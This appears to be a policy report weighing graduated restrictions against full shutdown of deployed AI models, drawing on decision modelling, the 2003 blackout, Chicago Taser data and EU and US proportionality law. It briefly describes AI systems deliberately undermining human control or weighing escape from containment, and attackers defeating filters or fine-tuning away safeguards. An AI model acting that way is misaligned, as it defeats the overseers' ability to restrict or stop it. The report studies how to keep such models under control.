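# Graduated restrictions on AI models: do they make intervention more credible or delay a needed shutdown?

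## What graduated restrictions are and what is in dispute

When a developer or regulator learns that a widely used AI model is dangerous, it can stop all use of the model, temporarily or permanently, which is a full shutdown. Or it can impose a graduated restriction, which limits the model's users, volume, capabilities or uses while some of the service continues. For example, the developer might cap the number of requests each customer can send per hour, cut the model off from the web, or close it to everyone except emergency services. Measures ordered from mild to severe form a ladder, with each measure as a rung and full shutdown usually at the top.

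Shutting down a widely used model breaks products that other companies have built on it, even those unconnected to the original danger. Restricting the model instead may leave part of the danger in place. People disagree about whether having milder measures available makes intervention more likely and more credible, or delays a shutdown that the danger requires.

### Five kinds of deployment correction

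The idea in its present form goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They based their procedure on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and took much of their list of measures from an appendix to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Most earlier work had dealt with testing models before release. O'Brien and colleagues asked what a company should do when testing has missed something, or when users find ways to make a released model more capable than its developer expected. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses their term when it refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

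A deployment correction, in their sense, belongs to one of five categories:

- Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list (an allowlist).
- Limits on frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts per hour, the number of end users, or the number of applications that others may build on the model.
- Limits on capabilities or features. The developer filters out dangerous outputs such as apparent malware or viral genome sequences, shortens the text that the model can take into account at once, or withdraws customers' ability to fine-tune the model, which means to train it further for their own purposes.
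- Limits on uses. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, or stops the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- Shutdown. The developer pulls the model from the market, cuts power to the servers, destroys the model, or bars its return until independent reviewers approve.

Everything on the list short of shutdown is a graduated restriction. O'Brien and colleagues claim that developers can combine these measures and fit them to the threat. For example, output filters suit cases where a single answer could be dangerous, such as the design of a biological weapon, while limits on frequency of use suit mass-produced misinformation and other dangers that grow with volume. A company could also let outside auditors keep using the full model and fine-tune it, while everyone else gets a reduced version.

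These five categories have no fixed order. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates them and places them on a spectrum, but it also treats them as measures to combine. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to setting an order when they recommend a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high threshold for shutdown. They do not hold that a developer must try the gentle responses first, and their three invented scenarios show how differently the tools can work. In one, a company restores an hourly cap on prompts after its model was used in a campaign to destabilise a small country, and lifts the cap some months later. In another, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a commercial one. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, and goes straight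 from banning individual attackers to removing the model altogether.

In the remaining scenario, the restrictions do escalate. An automatic rule closes a model to all but a few essential customers once users mark 3 per cent of its responses as unsatisfactory. Those customers keep receiving answers unrelated to their questions. By studying these answers, the security team works out that someone or something has hijacked the requests, and the team's leader shuts the model down in the small hours without waking the chief executive. The evidence that justifies the shutdown therefore comes from the period of partial restriction. The scenarios are illustrations and cannot show how often real companies would behave so well.

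The automatic rule in that story is a trigger, the stated condition that calls for a measure. The hours between the partial closure and the shutdown are the dwell time, the time a decision-maker stays on one rung before moving to the next. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure could develop faster than people can decide, and human ones where the case needs judgement or falls outside the thresholds set in advance. Developers do not always state their triggers, and without them each step depends on the willingness of whoever is in charge to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, which mentions reduced access, a return to an earlier version of the model and, "as a last resort", removal from the market. The assessment faults the plan for not specifying what would trigger a pause or withdrawal.

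Not everyone thinks graduated restrictions suit every incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control from cases in which control is lost through the interaction of many systems. Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation against a deliberate adversary, which adapts to each countermeasure, and a circuit-breaker for accidental loss of control. A circuit-breaker is an automatic interruption designed for quick reset, like the halts that stop trading when a stock exchange falls. It suits accidental cases because the process stops once something breaks the connections that sustain it. These proposals extend well beyond a single model, up to the shutdown of power grids, but they also support using one fast interruption for some dangers, where a series of gradual restrictions would add little.

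### Cheap, reversible and partial

Discussions of graduated restrictions tend to conflate three properties. A measure is partial if the model remains in service for some users or purposes. It is reversible if the authority can lift it and restore the earlier state without lasting loss. It is low-burden if it causes little loss or difficulty, though this depends on who is affected: the developer may lose revenue and reputation, customers may lose a product, and a regulator may face a lawsuit. Blocking one abusive account has all three properties, which is perhaps why it seems natural to conflate them.

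A partial measure can still be very disruptive. If a developer shortens the text that a model can handle, every application that relies on longer prompts stops working. A measure meant to affect only some users can also end up affecting all of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to a June 2026 order against foreign users by withdrawing two models from everyone, because it could not sort its users by nationality.

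Full shutdown can cause little disruption. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that produced false statements, within three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for others to depend on it. Shutdown can also be reversed after review if the model was suspended rather than destroyed. Removing a single dangerous capability leaves the rest of the model in service, but it may require retraining and long testing, and may introduce new faults. Lifting a restriction does not undo all its effects, because customers who moved to a competitor may stay there.

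The case for acting early is that an authority can act on weaker evidence if a mistaken measure would cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. Partial restrictions often meet both conditions, but not always, and a short, complete pause may meet them too. Evidence that authorities use less disruptive measures sooner is therefore not enough to support partial restrictions.

### Hosted models and released weights

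All these measures require someone to control access to the model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or a partner, and every request passes through an interface where the provider can identify the customer, count requests, filter the answer or refuse. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending requests to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Stolen copies pose the same problem. Business partners that hold the weights are an intermediate case, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that require them to carry out the developer's decisions.

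Some restrictions are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. These remain when the model file is copied, but a determined user can remove them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits at the point of use, and found that fine-tuning removes the controls built into the model, although controls on the surrounding platform can persist. Fifteen of the twenty use technology that commercial providers already run, but Ansari says they are ready only against users of low or medium capability and where the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

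An authority has some control over large deployments of released models, but almost none over copies running on private machines. Most large deployments run in cloud companies' data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could detect a harmful deployment and shut it down, whoever made the model. Neither full shutdown nor milder restrictions can be enforced on private copies, so the choice between them arises mainly for hosted models. Released models still affect that choice. In the leaked-model scenario, a released model defeats the filters on a hosted one, and if released models match the hosted model's abilities, restricting the hosted model achieves less.

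### Two questions in the word "credible"

The claim that graduated restrictions make intervention more credible can mean that the authority becomes more likely to act, or that others become more convinced it will. Strictly speaking, a threatened intervention is credible when others believe the authority will carry it out once its trigger is met. An authority may be determined to act without anyone believing it, in which case it deters no one and has to prove itself. Others may also believe an authority will act when it would not.

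Whether the authority will act depends on willingness, legal power and technical means. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, had two language models from different laboratories code them independently, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. It was mostly technical for physical harms and for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The incidents cover many kinds of AI system, so the figure does not measure how often the developers of large hosted models fail to act. It does suggest that graduated restrictions can help only so far, because a milder option may overcome reluctance but cannot supply a missing legal power or technical control.

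People can be reluctant to intervene even when they have the power and means to do so. Perez recounts that in February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button.

Whether others believe that an intervention will happen is a separate question, and the answer depends on who they are. A developer may wonder whether a regulator will act if the developer leaves a fault unrepaired, and a customer may wonder whether he will lose his account for misuse. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system considering an attempt to escape human control also faces more uncertainty when containment measures are credible. Gruetzemacher also argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. Both arguments rest on plausibility,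 and neither establishes the other.

It also matters which intervention people find credible. A regulator that often imposes rate limits may convince people that it will impose more of them without convincing them that it would ever shut a model down. Whether authorities act and whether the threat of action deters are also separate questions that need different evidence. Records of past decisions help answer the first. The second depends on how companies and users behave before any trigger is met. If the threat works, there will be few interventions to count, so a small number could mean either that deterrence is succeeding or that authorities are failing to act.

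### The two positions

Supporters of graduated restrictions claim that authorities with milder options intervene in more cases, and earlier, than authorities who can only shut a model down or leave it alone. O'Brien and colleagues designed their range of measures partly to "lower the barrier" to precautionary action. Testing the claim requires comparing what authorities did with what they would have done without the milder options. A count of restrictions is not enough, because some will be cases of displacement, in which the authority would have chosen full shutdown if the milder measure had not existed. The claim is strongest where the authority would otherwise have done nothing.

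Supporters also expect milder measures to survive better in court. Many legal systems require measures to be proportionate, meaning that they must suit their aim, go no further than needed and not burden people out of proportion to the benefit. The related rule of least restrictive means forbids an authority to use a harsher measure when a milder one would achieve the aim as well. In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) give policymakers similar practical advice, to look for the least disruptive mechanism "that will halt the incident". A mild measure that lets the harm continue does not meet that description. Statutes and judgments can show how far the legal advantage extends.

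The claim about deterrence is that developers and users take a threat more seriously when the authority could accept the consequences of carrying it out. If so, they should comply more readily under graduated restrictions than when shutdown is the only threat, even if the authority never acts.

Opponents answer that partial measures produce false reassurance, where people believe a measure has reduced a danger more than it has. For instance, training a model to refuse dangerous requests steers it away from certain outputs but does not directly remove the capability behind them, as O'Brien and colleagues themselves note. One can test whether a restriction produced false reassurance by comparing the danger that remained with what the people responsible believed about it.

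The objection about speed is that an authority imposing restrictions step by step spends time at each step and so reaches shutdown after the harm is done. The relevant evidence is how quickly harms unfold and how long institutions spend at each step. The original proposal does not prevent a developer from going directly to shutdown, so the objection applies only if people feel bound to try the milder restrictions first or the law requires them to.

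Opponents also fear that organisations will become less able to shut a model down if they use milder measures instead. Staff may never practise the full procedure, and customers may come to rely on a model that is always at least partly available. O'Brien and colleagues expected this dependence to deepen as models spread to more users and more sensitive work, and worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw them. But customers come to depend on any model that stays in service, restricted or not. Opponents would therefore have to show that graduated restrictions kept models in service that would otherwise have been withdrawn, or that organisations which rely on partial measures become slower and less reliable at stopping a model completely.

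## How a cheaper measure changes the decision to act

Supporters of graduated restrictions expect a milder option to lead to earlier intervention, while opponents expect it to replace shutdown. A simple decision model shows how both can be right about the same decision. The model is original to this report, uses invented numbers, and leaves out much that matters in practice.

### Three options and their thresholds

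Suppose a developer suspects that a deployed model will cause a harm of size L, and puts the probability at p. If the developer does nothing, the expected loss is pL. Shutdown prevents all of the harm but causes losses of C, which include customers' losses as well as the developer's. A restriction causes losses of c and prevents a share e of the harm, so the expected loss under it is c + (1 − e)pL. The developer chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

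In the model, c is smaller than C because shutdown usually disrupts customers more than a restriction does. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the disruption from a shutdown could cause large economic losses or even deaths.

If shutdown is the only measure available, it pays when p exceeds C/L. Once the restriction is available too, there are two thresholds:

- Restricting beats doing nothing when p exceeds c/(eL).
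- Shutdown beats restricting when p exceeds (C − c)/((1 − e)L).

Let L be 1,000, C be 100, c be 10 and e be 0.6. If shutdown is the only option, the developer acts once the probability of harm passes 10 per cent. Adding the restriction as an option lowers the threshold for acting to 1.7 per cent but raises the threshold for shutdown to 22.5 per cent. The table gives the expected loss from each option at four probabilities.

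| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Restrict | Shut down | Best choice if shutdown is the only measure | Best choice if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 14 | 100 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 100 | Do nothing | Restrict |
| 15% | 150 | 70 | 100 | Shut down | Restrict |
| 30% | 300 | 130 | 100 | Shut down | Shut down |

At 5 per cent, the restriction leads to an intervention that would not otherwise have happened, as supporters predict, but at 15 per cent it is used instead of a shutdown, as opponents predict.

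Both effects occur under the same condition. The threshold for acting falls below C/L if c/(eL) < C/L, and the threshold for shutdown rises above C/L if (C − c)/((1 − e)L) > C/L. Both inequalities simplify to e > c/C, which means that the share of the harm the restriction prevents must exceed its cost as a fraction of the cost of shutdown. In the example, the restriction prevents 60 per cent of the harm at 10 per cent of the cost of shutdown, so it easily meets this condition.

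The average of the two new thresholds, with a weight of e on the lower one and 1 − e on the higher one, is always C/L, the old threshold (here, 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 22.5 = 10). One threshold therefore cannot fall without the other rising. A restriction that fails the test does not change the decision. For example, one that prevented only 5 per cent of the harm would beat doing nothing only above a threshold of 20 per cent, and by then shutdown would already be the better choice.

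In this model, a restriction that makes it worth acting earlier, at low probabilities, will also replace shutdown over some range of higher probabilities.

### Why displacement need not be a mistake

At a probability of 15 per cent, choosing the restriction over shutdown reduces the expected loss from 100 to 70, because the developer accepts 60 of expected harm to avoid 90 of disruption. If the estimate of e is right and the harm does not grow while the restriction is in place, this is the better decision, even in cases where the harm later occurs. The developer can be worse off with the restriction than with shutdown if it overestimates e or if the problem gets worse by the day.

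Adding the restriction can still increase total harm. Across many cases like this one, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 30 per cent, the average loss per case is about 83 when shutdown is the only measure. Of that, 17 is harm and the rest is the cost of shutting models down. Adding the restriction cuts the average loss to about 66 but doubles the harm within it to 34. If the probabilities instead run evenly from 0 to 10 per cent, where the developer would never have chosen shutdown, the restriction cuts the average harm from 50 to 21.

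Much of the disagreement may be about which incidents people have in mind, even if they agree on every formula above. Someone who thinks that most incidents are doubtful cases, in which the realistic alternative is to do nothing, should expect restrictions to reduce harm, while someone thinking of cases serious enough to justify shutdown should expect restrictions to increase it. Anyone who considers the doubled harm unacceptable regardless of what it saves is in effect claiming that L should be higher than 1,000.

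The thresholds also depend on whose losses the decision-maker counts. A developer that counts only half of the harm will have thresholds twice as high, at 3.3 per cent for restricting and 45 per cent for shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a safety-conscious company that withdraws its model may fall behind less careful competitors, and this adds to what the company stands to lose from shutdown. They propose regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to correct for this.

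Fallback systems for customers, which they also recommend, directly lower C, the cost of shutdown. If these systems halved C to 50, the developer would shut down above 10 per cent instead of 22.5 per cent, and would still start restricting at 1.7 per cent. Lowering C therefore reduces displacement without giving up early action.

### When a decision cannot be undone

The analysis so far has assumed that each choice is final. In practice, the developer may learn more after acting, and can reverse some measures but not others. Economists have worked out the consequences of this for land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They considered the irreversible development of land whose future value in its natural state is still unknown.

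Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal. This holds even for a planner who isn't averse to risk, because the error comes from ignoring the value of later information.

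That worth is called quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

The value of waiting is a reason to delay whichever step cannot be undone. If the harm is irreversible, as when instructions for a dangerous pathogen have spread, that step is leaving the model in service. A restriction leaves some of the danger in place, whereas a suspension takes the model out of service entirely, and the developer can lift it later. The value of waiting therefore favours a temporary full shutdown over a restriction when the harm is irreversible and the shutdown is not.

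This effect can reverse the result of the simple model. Suppose the probability of danger is still 15 per cent and a review will establish whether the danger is real, but a dangerous AI model left running would do its harm before the review ended. The developer loses 20 by suspending the AI model during the review, and another 80 only if the review confirms the danger and the AI model stays off, for an expected total loss of 32. The restriction is worse, because it allows 60 of expected harm even before counting the loss from the restriction itself. When the choice was final, the expected total loss was 70 for the restriction and 100 for shutdown.

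The preference reverses if the shutdown is irreversible and the developer can repair the harm. Deleting the model would be irreversible, and a suspension might be too if it lasted long enough for customers to leave for good. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the loss of benefits it is meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues class both temporary withdrawal and destruction of the model as shutdown, but the value of waiting counts in favour of withdrawal and against destruction.

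All this depends on whether the developer can learn something. If a review cannot settle the question, the suspension either drags on or ends with no better evidence than before. The choice of measure can also affect what the developer learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's result concerns information that arrives over time whether or not development goes ahead. A restricted model is different because its remaining users generate evidence. A developer can test a suspended model in isolation, but those tests may not reproduce what happened in use. If only continued use would reveal the problem, restriction regains some of its advantage over suspension.

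### The load that nobody cut in 2003

The analysis above assumes that the decision-maker has a reasonable estimate of p, which the operators at the centre of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 lacked. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

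The 2003 blackout began when high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees. FirstEnergy, the local utility, lost three major lines serving Cleveland between 15:05 and 15:41, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. After a fourth line failed just before 16:06, nobody could stop the collapse.

FirstEnergy could have taken a partial measure by shedding load, which means disconnecting some customers so that the rest of the network survives. The investigators simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts made in the Cleveland-Akron area before 15:41. They doubted that this would have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but their modelling indicated that the fourth would have held. By the time the fourth line was about to fail, the cut needed had grown to 1,500 megawatts.

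Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, told reporters that with such a cut "it would have been a local Ohio problem" (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*). Those 1,500 megawatts were about 2.4 per cent of the load eventually affected. If lost load were the only harm, and the cut were certain to work, making the cut would have been worthwhile if the probability of collapse was above about 2.4 per cent.

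The operators had the authority and the duty to act, but did not because they did not know they were in an emergency. Their alarm system had failed at 14:14, and until about 15:45 they did not realise that their own lines were down, although neighbouring utilities and a power plant had telephoned with warnings. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and the company had no automatic load-shedding. Its plans for cutting demand in steps, from public appeals to disconnections, were designed mainly for power shortages, not overloaded lines.

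Neighbouring organisations did notice an overload and chose a milder measure. At 15:35 they began arranging to cut scheduled power transfers by 350 megawatts. Such cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes to have effect, and the overloaded line failed within about six minutes. The investigators later calculated that the cut would have done little for the overload even if it had arrived in time, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only shedding load would have helped. In the model's terms, the neighbours had chosen a measure with a low c and an e close to zero.

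The case therefore supports only part of the argument for milder measures. A small, early cut would probably have prevented a vast loss, but no one made it, even though the option was available. A developer whose monitoring misses an abuse would likewise fail to act, however mild the restrictions available to it. The industry's reliability council later required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an order. It also required software that checks the network every ten minutes and at least five days of emergency training for operators.

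The blackout is a limited test of the threshold model. The evidence that an early cut would have worked comes from simulation, and nobody can compare FirstEnergy with an otherwise similar utility that was unable to shed load. We also can't learn anything about displacement from it, because the larger loss was an accident rather than a measure anyone would have chosen.

### Tasers in Chicago

A change in Chicago police policy allows a more direct test, because it gave some officers a milder option that others already had. Before March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers carried Tasers, weapons that disable a person with an electric shock. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares changes in patrol officers' and sergeants' use of force between 2005 and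 2015. Sergeants had Tasers throughout, so the comparison uses changes in their use of force to account for whatever else was changing in the city.

Ba and Grogger's account of an officer's choice closely resembles the threshold model. The officer weighs the time an arrest will take, the risk of injury to the officer or the suspect, and the risk of discipline, and uses more force as resistance increases. An intermediate weapon can replace both lesser and greater force. It can also increase the total use of force if officers find it easier than persuasion, a pattern that earlier researchers called "lazy cop syndrome".

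At first, Tasers mostly added to the force already in use. In the two and a half years after the change, patrol officers used Tasers far more often, and their total use-of-force incidents rose by about 10 per cent relative to sergeants. The evidence for that rise is weak, since chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in ten. Use of lesser force fell slightly, though the evidence for that is also weak, and use of more serious force showed no clear change.

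The pattern changed from September 2012. Tasers replaced both lesser force and more serious force such as punches and batons, and total incidents were about 14 per cent lower than expected from the comparison with sergeants. Just before this, the department had bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers, adding material on medical risks and officers' personal legal liability. Ba and Grogger suggest that training matters, but their design cannot isolate its effect because patrol officers and sergeants were trained together.

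Patrol officers' rate of incidents hardly changed, from 2.59 a month per 100 officers before the change to 2.63 after the retraining. The estimated 14 per cent fall arises because the rate among sergeants rose from 1.62 to 2.03. It is a real effect only if patrol officers' rate would have risen in the same way without Tasers. The two groups' rates moved in parallel before 2010, which makes that assumption reasonable but does not prove it.

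Firearm use is the closest equivalent to full shutdown, and Ba and Grogger (2018) found no significant change in it in either period. Their estimates are imprecise because only 733 of 36,112 recorded incidents involved a firearm. For the period after retraining, the estimates are compatible with anything from a very large fall to a modest rise. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, Ba and Grogger (2019) again found a large increase in Taser use with no decrease in gun use.

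A training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe had a different result. When faced with a potentially lethal threat, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with 7 of 32 who also had Tasers. The exercise was small, and officers may behave differently when the danger is real.

The results give some support to both halves of the threshold model. The milder option led to some additional intervention at first and replaced harsher force later, though it did not measurably displace the harshest force. It is doubtful how far these results apply to AI. Police officers decide alone and within seconds, and they often draw a gun against a threat that a Taser could not safely stop. A developer considering shutdown has more time and involves more people, and a restriction may be a closer substitute for shutdown than a Taser is for a gun, so displacement could well be more common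 than it was in Chicago.

The records are also incomplete for minor force. Officers had to report every use of a Taser, but they had to report minor force against people who offered little resistance only if someone was injured or claimed to be. The count of incidents therefore rose when a Taser replaced an unreported hold or a conversation. Some of the initial increase may reflect harsher treatment of people the police would have dealt with anyway, rather than action in cases they would previously have left alone.

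## What proportionality and least-restrictive-means rules require

In the threshold model, the decision-maker picks the measure with the lowest expected loss. A developer deciding whether to withdraw its own AI model is roughly free to choose this way, within the limits of its contracts. A public authority that orders a withdrawal may have to defend the order in court, where the developer can argue that a milder measure would have been enough.

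A milder order may survive such a challenge more easily, as supporters of graduated restrictions expect. But once milder measures exist, a developer can cite them against any shutdown order. Which effect is larger depends on what judges accept as an alternative and who has to prove that it would fail.

### The European test

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the EU treaties. The working version of the test comes from *Fedesa*, a challenge to an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. There the Court of Justice (1990) held that an authority may prohibit an economic activity only on these conditions:

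- The prohibition is appropriate, meaning that it can achieve a legitimate aim.
- The prohibition is necessary. Where there is a choice between several appropriate measures, the authority must take the least onerous.
- The disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aims.

The challengers argued that the hormone ban failed every condition. According to Quimbee's *R v. Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food ex parte Fedesa*, they said that the ban was unworkable and would create a dangerous black market, that educating consumers would address public concern better, and that the disadvantages outweighed any benefit. The judges rejected all of these arguments. They gave the legislature wide discretion over agricultural policy and would have struck the ban down only if it had been manifestly inappropriate. They also accepted that an important aim can justify heavy financial losses for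 some traders.

The condition of necessity, as Feshti and Golemi explain, applies only where several measures are equally suitable for the objective and differ in how far they limit other interests. It therefore doesn't require a regulator to choose a gentler measure that achieves less. Suppose the European Commission wants to stop a model from giving out workable instructions for a pathogen. A cap on prompts per hour would be gentler than withdrawing the model, but it isn't equally suitable, because one answer may be enough to do the harm. A filter that reliably caught every such answer would be equally suitable, and the Commission would have to use it instead of withdrawal. If users could get round the filter, the Commission would no longer have to choose it.

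The Court applied this reasoning to a ban on Japanese fishery products, imposed after inspectors found poor hygiene in Japanese plants. An importer argued that the Commission should have checked the fish on arrival instead. According to a summary by Lexploria, a legal research service, the Court answered that controls at the production stage were considerably more effective and practical than controls on import. Output filters on an AI model resemble import controls because they inspect each output but leave the model itself unchanged.

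The judges in *Fedesa* applied the test leniently because they were reviewing a policy for a whole sector. EU judges would probably look more closely at the facts and reasons behind an order against one company's model, although they also defer to regulators on complex technical assessments.

### The American tests

The United States has no general rule that regulators must act proportionately. Some constitutional rights and statutes, however, require them to use the least restrictive means, and the AI Kill Switch Act contains a proportionality clause.

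The strictest version is strict scrutiny, which courts apply when the government restricts speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest, and if a less restrictive measure would serve that interest, it must use that measure. *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) held that the government must prove that a plausible, less restrictive alternative would be ineffective. Congress had required cable operators to scramble sexual channels completely or show them only at night, because imperfect scrambling let pictures and sound reach homes that had not subscribed. Most operators chose the night hours, so their subscribers could not watch for sixteen hours a day, even in homes without children. Another section of the same Act already required operators to block a channel, free of charge, for any household that asked.

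The Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Once a challenger offers a plausible and less restrictive alternative, the government must prove that it would be ineffective. The government had evidence that fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers asked for blocking during the year or more that litigation kept the scrambling rule on hold. But households might not have known they could ask, or few of them might have had a problem, and the government lost because it could not show which explanation was right. The majority added that an alternative does not fail merely because it is inconvenient or works imperfectly. The dissenters objected that blocking on request was not similarly effective, because it depended on parents discovering the problem and acting on it.

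A shutdown order would face this test only if judges treated it as a restriction on the content of speech. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model's output, and an order aimed at a dangerous capability might not count as a content restriction even if the output is protected.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much the choice of test matters. A 2024 law barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because Congress could justify it by the risk that China would obtain users' data. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to further an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than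 necessary.

TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on sharing data, and a security agreement it had spent years negotiating with the government. By TikTok's account, the agreement would have let the government suspend the app if the company broke certain obligations, which made it a partial restriction backed by a threat of shutdown. The Court did not require the government to prove that these measures would fail. It held that a law of this kind is not invalid just because a milder alternative might adequately serve the government's interest, and it upheld the law without dissent. The ruling did not make the threat credible. The app went offline for less than a day, and President Trump then postponed enforcement several times.

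Judges review most decisions by American regulators differently, asking whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The agency need not choose the mildest measure, but it must consider the important aspects of the problem and give reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a rule that gave carmakers a choice between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that the seatbelts would do little good and dropped the whole rule without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court held that the agency had to address an alternative already within its existing standard, though not every conceivable alternative.

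### Whether milder steps must come first

None of these tests requires an authority to try milder measures before a severe one, though it must consider them and, under strict scrutiny, prove that they would fail. The necessity condition in *Fedesa* concerns the measures available when the authority decides, and an authority can judge in advance that a measure will not work.

Trying a milder measure first produces evidence that makes a severe one easier to defend. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in the TikTok case, doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive even strict scrutiny, partly because the government had spent years exploring alternatives with the company and had found them inadequate. A cautious agency lawyer might therefore recommend starting with restrictions even where the law allows an immediate shutdown. This indirect pressure gives opponents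 of graduated restrictions a better argument than any legal duty to try milder measures first.

Some statutes do impose such a duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that wants to suspend or revoke a licence must usually first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply. The duty does not apply if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The Act's rule would cover AI developers only if they needed federal licences.

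The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 combines both approaches. If a coal operator's violation creates no imminent danger, the inspector sets a deadline of up to 90 days to correct it and orders mining to stop only if the operator misses the deadline. If the violation creates an immediate danger to public health or safety, or threatens significant and imminent environmental harm, the inspector must stop the mining, or the part of it causing the danger, at once.

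In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an authority may act before giving a company a hearing when it needs to act quickly to protect public health and safety. The Court rejected mining companies' argument that closure before a hearing denied them due process of law. It relied on the statute's criteria for closure and on prompt review, under which an operator could ask for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days. Closure orders also lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The Court accepted that inspectors would make some mistakes, as in any regulatory programme.

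*Hodel* is about when a company must be given a hearing, so an authority must still choose a suitable measure. The statute in that case narrowed the choice by limiting the order to the dangerous part of the mine where possible. An AI statute could limit orders in the same way, but only for dangers that developers can isolate.

EU judges have also accepted early action under uncertainty. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of a possible link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, holding that the EU's institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk are fully apparent.

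### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written graduated measures for AI models into law. Article 93 of its AI Act, which Holistic AI's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces, concerns general-purpose models, the kind that can perform a wide range of tasks. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with its general duties under the Act, such as documentation;
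- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to matter across the EU;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the article calls these requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for the models inside them. Applied to models by analogy, withdrawal would prevent further supply, and recall would also end existing use. A full recall of a hosted model would therefore shut it down throughout the EU.

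The article does not require the Commission to take these measures in order. It even requires an evaluation showing serious concern before mitigation but not before recall, the more severe measure. Recall probably needs no less evidence, though, because proportionality still applies and the Commission could hardly show that a recall was necessary without seriously assessing the risk.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot insist on one before a recall. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures during the dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare "that there are no further grounds for action".

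That declaration could make it harder to intervene later. Suppose a provider promises better filters, the Commission accepts, and users defeat the filters six months later. The provider could argue that the Commission had closed the matter and that the provider had invested on that basis. Article 93 has no clause expressly allowing the Commission to reopen the case. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, have similar procedures for accepting commitments, but both expressly allow the Commission to reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

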